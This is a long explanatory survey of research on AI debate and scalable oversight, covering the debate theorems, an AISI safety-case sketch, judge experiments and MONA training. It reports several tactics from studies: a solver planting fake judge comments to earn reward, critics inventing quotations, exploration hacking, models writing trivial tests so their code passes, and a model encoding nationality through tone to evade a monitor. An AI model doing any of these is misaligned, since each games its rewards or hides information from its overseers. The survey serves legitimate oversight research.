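where ε is the highest chance that any one subclaim is wrong and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the conclusion is. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. The conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If each is wrong with probability ε, then on average a fraction ε of them are wrong, so the chance that a quarter are wrong is at most 4ε. This gives ρ = 4. In a deduction with 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100.

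If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is the right way to err, because people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on getting many uncertain judgements exactly right. An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake, and the abstract now claims only to "mitigate" the obfuscation problem.

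### The best possible rules

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (autumn 2026), Li, Xun and colleagues found simpler rules for the same stable arguments. The first system breaks its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent can win immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

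Suppose the first system claims that 66 of 99 papers support its conclusion, and that a majority would be enough. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so checking one of the 66 at random will expose a false claim at least a quarter of the time. If the first system claims only 50 of 99, one bad paper could overturn the conclusion, and the opponent wins by pointing this out.

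Suppose that each paper's reliability rests on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, with the same two-thirds majority claimed every time. The bottom layer then has 99³, or about 970,000, claims. If the conclusion is false, a single debate, which follows one path down, ends at a lie with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Running 300 debates catches a false conclusion more than 99% of the time. In general, the number of debates needed grows with ρᵈ, where d is the number of layers.

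These rules also guarantee that honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the opponent does. Prover-estimator debate works only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on what the prover does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do fundamentally better if human judgement can be used only by asking for it one question at a time. This fits what Barnes and Christiano had suspected, that people could trust only arguments small or robust enough for a random search to expose the flaws. They also believed that many important decisions have no such arguments.

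The coastal city's flood plan might be one of these decisions. If the whole plan depends on one forecast of sea level, it is unstable even if hundreds of its other claims are sound. A long mathematical proof is unstable too, though a proof assistant can check it without debate. Debate looks most useful for conclusions that rest on plenty of independent evidence, such as those of a medical review.

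### Whether AI's advantage is computing power

All these theorems are about limited computation, and people may need help for a different reason. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computing power than in what it has learned. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Every physical computer, including any AI, probably obeys the same limits on what it can compute efficiently.
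2. Even a superhuman AI is therefore unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone of problems in PSPACE.
3. When AI seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does with protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.
4. A theory of how to supervise AI should therefore be about learning.

The argument is good, but ordinary speed matters more than it implies. An AI that can read 970,000 papers in a day has a large advantage over a person who would need several lifetimes to read them, even though both are doing the same kind of task. The theory of debate describes that advantage well but is much less informative about one like AlphaFold's.

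Lechner and colleagues also point out that training may never find a winning strategy even when one exists. In one toy example, a question has two possible answers. The judge reaches the right verdict if the first system uses a particular argument, and otherwise goes along with whatever the opponent says. In the worst case, the opponent loses every round whatever it does, so the usual way of scoring debaters counts always agreeing with the first system as an optimal strategy. With probability 1/4, the first system starts with the wrong answer and the wrong argument. The opponent agrees and the judge accepts the answer, so the first system wins every round and never changes its answer.

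Scoring the opponent only on the rounds it could have won fixes the problem in this example. But in another example, opposed systems scored this way can still be wrong half the time, while two systems that cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake. So opposition, which the original proposal relied on, is not always the best way to learn.

Their result about the judge is more worrying. Suppose the systems would learn after d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d. In ordinary machine learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels need only add slightly more than k mistakes. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and real training may be less sensitive to wrong verdicts. But they show that having a mostly reliable judge doesn't guarantee that the system will be too.

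### Skills that do not break into steps

If AI's advantage is mainly learned, debate may be least reliable on the questions where people most need it. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert may trust a concept because it has worked in hundreds of cases, as with the emergency doctors' hunches about infection. In a debate, the expert would have to build a separate argument from simpler ideas, and might not be able to find the flaws in that argument.

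The judge doesn't always need to understand the concepts in a debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, which ends in a dispute over whether one statement about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints" follows from three others. A person who has never heard of either term can still see that if A is the left adjoint of B, there is only one B, and nothing has more than one left adjoint, then there is only one A. But Irving and colleagues doubt that this will always work, because much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can reduce to rules.

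Debate would only partly help people understand AlphaZero's odd bishop move. It could show that the move beats the grandmaster's choice in one line of play after another, but it couldn't show the pattern that led AlphaZero to consider the move. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to play it. Debate would help less with a hunch about next year's economy, because nobody can play out the alternatives.

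A system could defend a hunch by citing its record on similar cases, which seems reasonable, and an opponent could look for ways the new case differs. With the pneumonia model, an opponent might have asked what treatment the asthma patients in the records had received. But the judge would then be assessing a track record, with all the usual problems, and debate would only help to find those problems.

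### Persuading the judge

Irving and colleagues raise the worry that training systems to win over a judge could train them to manipulate people. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a system might do best by telling the judge what they want to hear. Irving and colleagues reply that ordinary training on human approval has the same problem, without an opponent to point it out. In a debate, if one system flatters the judge or hides a weak point, the other can win by exposing it.

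This is an advantage over a single persuasive adviser, but it works only if judges are more likely to recognise manipulation when someone points it out than to fall for it. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, teaching people to judge better, and limiting debate to the kinds of question that people judge well. They think there may be a threshold of competence above which the debaters' ability is the only limit, but they don't claim to know whether people are above it.

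A judge could also reach the right verdict but be misled about something else. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A system could prove that it is by choosing true evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. The judge may then blame the maintenance crew, even though nobody has debated whether it was at fault.

Their theorems show how this can happen in doubly-efficient debate. A system can slant each of its probability estimates by an amount too small for the opponent to challenge successfully, and over a long debate the slants can reveal a lot about the side question. This result measures the information in the debate and doesn't show that a human judge would notice or believe it. Holland and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, which lets the opponent challenge a slant that persists over many statements. It takes more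 work from the judge and covers only this kind of slant. It is much harder to check whether the evidence as a whole gives a fair picture.

### The comparison with science

The history of science gives some reason for optimism. Scientists have often reached truths that nobody could have checked at the outset, partly by arguing. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, no one could settle the question, and most geologists rejected the idea. By the late 1960s most of them had accepted it, without a superhuman judge to supervise them.

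But new evidence, much of it from the ocean floor, settled the matter after half a century of argument had failed to do so. The argument did help geologists see which evidence would count. A debate between AI systems could similarly end with a proposal for an experiment, but that would help only if somebody could carry it out.

Peer review, in which researchers have to convince other experts that their work is good, is the part of science most like debate, and its record is mixed. In several fields, researchers learned to search their data for striking results that reviewers would accept, and others could not reproduce many of those results. Science also depends on people who care about the answer and report evidence against their own views. Debate is meant for systems that may not care, so the success of science is only partial evidence that debate would work. Science does show that people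 can get beyond what they can initially check, but it supports relying on experiments more than on judges.

### What else has to be true

Even a perfect set of rules for debate wouldn't make an AI system safe to use. In 2025 the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case that set out what else would be needed. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Irving co-wrote the sketch.

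The sketch imagines an AI that does research inside an AI company. It works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people a week or two, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The case for safety depends on four claims:

1. Training has brought the systems close to their best possible play.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
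3. The error rate stays that low while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to a disaster.

The first claim fails if a system deliberately avoids some winning arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. The authors call this exploration hacking and don't know how to rule it out. Lechner and colleagues have since raised another doubt, that even systems that hold nothing back may not learn to debate well.

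The second claim holds only if the rules defeat obfuscated arguments and the relevant questions have stable arguments. The results of Li and colleagues strengthen the case where stable arguments exist, but they don't show how often they do. A system can also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that every part is true but the whole is false. Questioning separate copies of the system can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include that step.

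The third claim depends on continuing both the debates and the training while the system is in use. The fourth depends on good security and on how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm. If the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and one in a thousand is bad, it will take about ten bad actions. That might be acceptable if sabotaging a research project would take a hundred, but not if one would be enough. The paper says that both claims break down in high-stakes uses, and that the overall argument "isn't that strong with current techniques". This is a significant concession, because the paper favours debate and calls for developing it further.

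The case also depends on the people who judge the debates. Random mistakes should average out during training, but training would teach the systems to exploit any mistake that judges make consistently. No theorem about debate can show how often people make such mistakes. One proposal is to measure this through trial debates on questions with known answers, such as problems in mathematics, but people who judge those debates well may judge badly when nobody knows the answer.

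## What experiments with weaker judges have found

Researchers test debate with questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. They count how often the judge picks the right answer with a debate, with some other kind of help, and with no help.

### How such experiments are possible

One design is called sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts answer questions with the AI's help, and the experimenters compare their answers with those of experts who know more than the AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed the design in 2021. Anthropic tried a simple version the next year that did not use debate. People who chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model did alone, and better than they did without it.

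In the other design, the debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge has not. The stories are science fiction, so the judge can't know the answers from elsewhere. Software marks which of the debaters' quotations appear in the story. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that hiding a text from the judge is a common stand-in for sandwiching because it is easier to repeat.

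Both designs test gaps that a human could close. A judge could read the hidden story in about half an hour and would understand any passage that a debater quoted. In sandwiching, some people already know the answer, so it is within human reach. By contrast, a debate about one of AlphaZero's stranger chess moves might depend on ideas that nobody has. Success in these experiments therefore doesn't show that debate would work with superhuman systems. Failure is worrying, but it may only mean that the debaters argued badly.

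### Debates about hidden stories

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a story answer questions about it by writing one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not help judges choose the right answer. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but the judges still did no better.

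Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got the first clearly positive result for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited much of New York University's debating team and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then got a similar result with AI debaters.

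| Study | Debaters or adviser | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People | 72.2% | – | 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

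The most likely reason for the conflict is that judges in the two-turn study could look at the story itself for up to five minutes, so they could find evidence without the debaters' help. In the later studies, judges saw only what the debaters quoted, so debate helped partly by showing them relevant passages. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

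The skill of the debaters and advisers also mattered. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with experienced human debaters, judges' accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. They traced 46% of the judges' mistakes in human debates to an honest debater who had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In human consultancy, 52% of the mistakes came from advisers who obscured the evidence. As skill increases, the first kind of mistake should become less common and the second more common.

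Khan and colleagues tested this by making their models more persuasive. Each debater wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the most convincing one without knowing the right answer. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. This result is some of the best evidence for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

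One reservation is that developers had already trained these models to be honest, which may have handicapped the ones assigned to lie. Another is that the AI judge was gullible. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that it believed a single adviser about 90% of the time. But Samuel Arnesen and colleagues later trained a better-calibrated judge and trained a model to win debates. They found that judges still became more accurate as debaters improved.

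Human judges' confidence also helped predict whether their verdicts were correct. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for further study.

### Debates with nothing hidden

A superhuman system would have better skills as well as more information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic, science and other subjects in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and AI models played every part, including the judge.

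Debate beat consultancy on all kinds of task, but it compared less favourably with giving the judge no help. When the experimenters hid an article from the judge, debate beat guessing without the article, but judges did best when they read it themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate helped one weaker judge slightly and gave another no clear benefit. Both the weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters were more accurate answering alone. Longer debates did not help.

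Consultancy is easy to outperform because the experimenters make the adviser defend a wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would therefore score 50%. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time, so the same judge would score 84% without catching any mistakes.

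Their real judges behaved somewhat like this one, finding the adviser about equally convincing whether it had chosen rightly or wrongly. With an opponent present, judges noticed far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones, so overall accuracy was no better, and sometimes worse. Whether debate is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm. If the judge's verdicts will be used to train the system, accepting wrong answers is probably worse, because training would reinforce them.

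### How supervision holds up as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how supervision changes as the supervised system pulls ahead. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it:

- **Debate:** a judge tries to pick the right answer after hearing two debaters.
- **Mafia:** five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly killing them.
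- **Backdoor code:** the overseer looks for a harmful function that another model has hidden in a program.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the overseer's rating at the game and E_H is its opponent's. Equal players each win half the time. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins 1 time in 11.

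The researchers then estimated how skill at each game depends on general ability, measured by models' ratings on a public leaderboard. In debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly more persuasive debaters. In backdoor code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. The stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked but didn't hide them any better.

An overseer might also supervise a slightly stronger system, then trust that system to supervise the next. The whole chain fails if any stage does, so five stages that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated that the best number of stages would succeed 51.7% of the time for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoor code and 9.4% for wargames.

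Debate's lead in this list means very little. A judge who picks one of two answers at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games, so a success rate of 51.7% is barely better than having no debate. The numbers also may not hold elsewhere, since they come from simple games between older models that the researchers had told to misbehave. The method is more useful than the numbers because it tests how large a gap a given kind of supervision can tolerate, which a single accuracy score doesn't show.

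### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared consultancy and debate without requiring any model to defend an answer it thought was wrong, the requirement that had made consultancy too easy to beat. In both, one model solved a problem and defended its solution. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, so software could score every verdict.

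They scored judges with a measure called macro-F1. For right solutions, and then separately for wrong ones, they calculated

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

and averaged the two results. Suppose that 80 of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 80%, but its F1 is 0.89 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. The measure gives little credit to a judge who never objects.

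| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | How often the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 53% |

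The last column covers debates in which the judge reached the right verdict. The range in the first row reflects two ways of instructing the judge.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held where debate failed. When the gpt-oss judge read only the solver's defence, it did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts, but it did so less often when a critic was present.

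In the three successful pairs, the judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is better than the trade-off in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, perhaps because the critic could agree with a good solution. An objection from such a critic is some evidence of a mistake, whereas an opponent who has to object every time will object to right answers too. The newer models may also have been better at finding real flaws.

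Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds changed almost nothing. This suggests a short procedure for labelling answers, in which one model answers, another criticises once and the judge decides. The experiment therefore gives little support to the long exchanges that debate theorems rely on. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on debate.

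### Cooperation instead of opposition

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models try to resolve their disagreement together by looking for its crux, the specific claim or step that led them to different answers. Over up to five turns, each model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. In the comparison debates, both had to defend their original answers throughout.

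The researchers started with expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept those on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two much weaker models, which averaged the following scores:

| Help for the judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did poorly here. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge could have matched debate's score by choosing between them at random.

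It is less clear that the cooperative method is good *supervision*. The two models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge therefore contributed almost nothing, and the score mostly measures how often the models reached the correct answer through discussion. Before any discussion, the more accurate model in each pair had been right on 64.6% of these questions. A judge who knew the models' track records could have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion and always trusting that model.

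Jiang and colleagues assume that the models honestly try to find the right answer, and acknowledge that two models can agree on a wrong one. Debate is meant for cases where an overseer can't assume the models are honest. Cooperation had its largest advantage with the weakest judges, while debate did about three points better with stronger ones.

This helps reconcile the results with those of Elasky and colleagues, whose smallest judge didn't benefit from debate either. A judge that can't check an objection gains little from hearing one. Jiang and colleagues also forced one model in every debate to defend a wrong answer, which Elasky and colleagues didn't do.

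### Training with debate

In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the models to debate, but the original proposal was to *train* systems by debate. Training adds the risk of reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, the solver received a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received the remaining 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but did not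 use them in training.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

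The difference in peak accuracy was small. On new problems, the solver reached 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% when true answers supplied the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The stability matters more, because developers who don't know the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right moment. A method whose accuracy levels off is much safer than one whose accuracy slowly declines while its scores improve.

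But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections, which persuaded the judge, and it soon won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit its objections to 150 words. They think debate training probably produces this kind of exploitation by default. The limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining some real mistakes, which take more than 150 words to explain.

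Training incentives also overrode the critic's instructions. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions but rewarded them only for defeating the solver, and these critics learned to nitpick as much as the others. Incentives could improve behaviour too. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned through training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. This is a mild test, however, because a system with bad goals of its own might be harder to correct than one given a bad instruction.

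With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply helped the judge considerably. This conflicts with the earlier findings that extra rounds add nothing. A plausible explanation is that models not trained to win seldom make up quotations, so a reply has less to correct.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate made the solver more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. The models in that experiment had already nearly mastered their problems. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is why Wells and colleagues had to weaken the solver by limiting how long it could reason. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real mistakes to find, so inventing some may be its best way to win.

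### People and models as judges

Nearly all the experiments from 2024 onwards used a weaker model in place of a human judge, which is faster and cheaper. These experiments are good evidence about what people could do only if models and people respond to debates in similar ways. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both as judges.

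One study used pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Judges chose a statement from a pair, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The study included 507 people across several versions of the experiment. About half started with a false belief about the subject in general.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028). It did not meaningfully change among those who questioned a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Majority votes among people who had read the same debate were correct 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were correct 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss a debate before answering again did not improve accuracy further.

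The effect of debate varied widely between judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% before the debate to 90.4% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain that fall. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A researcher who had tested only one of these judges could have concluded that debate helps, makes no clear difference or does serious harm.

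In panels of copies of one model, judges also tended to switch to the majority's answer. Judges in the minority switched more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels that mixed different models did not have this problem, so copies of one judge are a poor substitute for a panel of people.

Even so, the contrast between people and models is less clear than the title suggests. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had less to learn than the people did. When Carro and colleagues told the models to hold false beliefs, some of the models may just have been following that instruction. The human result also has a weakness, because a group that happens to start at 41% would rise towards 50% if everybody answered again at random. The group with a single adviser started too close to 50% for that to happen. The final score of 57.6% is only slightly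 better than guessing.

Earlier studies that used one model as judge therefore can't show whether debate would help people, whatever their results. People were also better judges than models in the hidden-story debates by Khan and colleagues, so disappointing results such as those of Jiang and colleagues may underestimate human judges. But AI companies are likely to use models as judges anyway, since training needs far more verdicts than people can give. Experiments with models are direct evidence for that use, and they suggest testing the particular judge that will be used.

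### Whether one AI's explanation exposes its mistakes

Most people who use AI today get both an answer and its explanation from a single system. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims. Some read a language model's explanation of whether the claim was true, and others read passages that a search system had found. The two groups were about equally accurate, and those with explanations worked faster. But people tended to believe the explanations even when they were wrong.

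Si and colleagues then had the model argue both that the claim was true and that it was false, much like a single-turn debate. People relied less on wrong explanations, but overall they did not do significantly better than people who had only read the search results. This fits the early results from Parrish and colleagues, whose judges could also consult a source and gained nothing from hearing both sides.

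Jones and colleagues, who found that people struggle to detect an AI adviser that is always wrong, also looked at how confident people had been beforehand. Arguments for false answers persuaded unsure people as effectively as arguments for true ones, but were less successful with people who were already confident of the truth. However, confidence was a poor guide to who knew the truth, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

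Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offered a general account of such results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps people decide when to trust an AI only if it makes the answer easier to check. Describing how the AI reasoned is not enough. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out, anyone can check by following a line it draws through the maze. If an AI predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, a list of the factors it considered doesn't help the reader tell whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld think most decisions are more like the second case, whatever the explanation.

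Their account also reconciles several experiments that seem to conflict. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, the AI's explanations helped with law-school logic questions, where a reader can test each step against the rules, but on visual puzzles they only made people more confident. Verified quotations helped judges who could not see the stories because the quotations were pieces of the evidence itself. In the programming tasks, the most helpful critics could name an input that would make the program fail, which the judge could then work through. In each case, the judge could check the useful part without trusting whoever supplied it.

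Checking one step of an argument may still be difficult. In the debate theorems, the judge decides only the last disputed step, but in nearly all the experiments the judge read the whole exchange. The research organisation Ought tested a setup closer to the theory in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). It collected short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument.

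Participants could identify some bad arguments, because a false claim often needed an implausible step. But they frequently disagreed about whether a step was valid, so the method was unreliable even for short arguments. Each extra step gives people another chance to reject a sound argument by mistake. Debate avoids this problem because the judge sees only one step, but one of the debaters chooses that step and could learn to pick the kind that people most often get wrong.

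## Whether to train AI only for reasoning people can follow

Debate is a way to judge a system that already knows more than its overseers. Developers could instead try to keep a system from learning anything that people can't follow. They could use process-based training, which rewards a system for steps that an overseer can follow and endorse, whereas outcome-based training rewards it for results, however it reached them.

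Suppose a company trains an AI to run a warehouse. If the company rewards low costs and punctual deliveries, the AI might find a layout that no manager would have thought of. It might also start marking late parcels as delivered, and unless somebody checks with the customers, training will reward that too. If a manager instead rewards each proposed change that seems sensible before it is tried, the AI has much less to gain from falsifying records. But it also gets no reward for the new layout unless the manager can see why it would work.

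*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares the strategies that human experts understand to the area under a spotlight. Debate and similar methods try to widen the spotlight, while the method proposed in the paper keeps the AI inside it. The paper credits Uesato and colleagues (2022) with proposing rewards for individual steps, but adds a restriction on what those rewards may depend on.

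### AlphaGo's move 37

A move in Go is the most famous example of what we could lose under such a restriction. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, top players at first took its move 37 for a blunder. The part of AlphaGo that predicted human play put the chance of a human making that move at about 1 in 10,000. According to Farquhar and colleagues, experts only understood after the game that the move was brilliant.

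A human overseer would almost certainly not have approved the move beforehand. If people had scored each of AlphaGo's moves by how good it looked, this one would have scored badly, and training would have taught AlphaGo to avoid such moves. An overseer who spent weeks exploring the position might have changed their mind, but AlphaGo learned from millions of games, and nobody could spend weeks on every odd move.

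An overseer would readily have approved the move after the game, but one win is weak evidence that a move was good, since AlphaGo might have won in spite of it. And if an overseer approves whatever leads to wins, the approval adds no information beyond the result, so training on it is still outcome-based training.

In Go that does no harm, because the rules define winning completely and a player can't fake a win. In other tasks, the score may leave something out. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a baffling strategy with a high score could then be a real discovery or a bad plan that leads the system into situations where the score is wrong. People may not be able to tell which. Move 37 therefore strongly supports outcome-based training when the score is right, but it is a poor guide to tasks like running the warehouse.

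Studying the results of a surprising move can also help experts understand it, and they can then approve similar moves in advance. Human Go players, for example, have improved since 2016 by learning from machines. The range of moves people can endorse may therefore grow, though more slowly than what AI can do. But if a plan's success was faked, studying it would teach experts the wrong lesson.

### Rewarding each step by its expected value

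MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which means that training is short-sighted and the overseer is not. When ordinary reinforcement learning, the standard way of training with rewards, adjusts how a system takes its first step, it aims to increase

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the reward for that step and r₂ to r_T are the rewards for all the later ones. (Many versions give later rewards less weight.) MONA replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

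r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the first step will help later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, because the overseer can reward a step that will be useful much later. But the foresight comes from the overseer, so the system gains nothing in training from a step that secretly sets up a high reward later.

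One of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that is now very old. The model first wrote tests for a programming task and received a reward if the tests were correct. Then it wrote the program and received a reward for passing its own tests. This invites cheating, because easy tests can be perfectly correct. With made-up numbers, the rewards might look like this:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | What ordinary training counts | What MONA counts for the tests |
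|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Easy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training encourages a model to write easy tests, while MONA gives it no reason to. In the experiment, the ordinarily trained model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. It received high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA received lower rewards during training but wrote better programs, although both models received the same kind of feedback.

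In another experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the applicants' nationality, though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little money left over. The model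 trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.

A model can develop this kind of code even when nobody punishes it for speaking plainly. In one run, the researchers accidentally *rewarded* mentions of nationality, and the model still left nationality out and used tone instead. This is evidence that the monitor did not drive the model to use a code.

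### What MONA gives up

The loan experiment also tested whether approval could depend on results. The researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each application, and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The hidden code came back, because the fixed copy also responded to tone. This is why Farquhar and colleagues insist that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer. The overseer can put great effort into that judgement, for example by running a prediction market or a research project, but has to make it before seeing how the plan turns out.

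The MONA paper acknowledges that the method will achieve less reward than ordinary training "almost by definition", and that it would make a move like AlphaGo's move 37 "difficult, if not impossible". The paper still argues that MONA could produce superhuman systems. This is plausible because people can often recognise a good step that they wouldn't have thought of.

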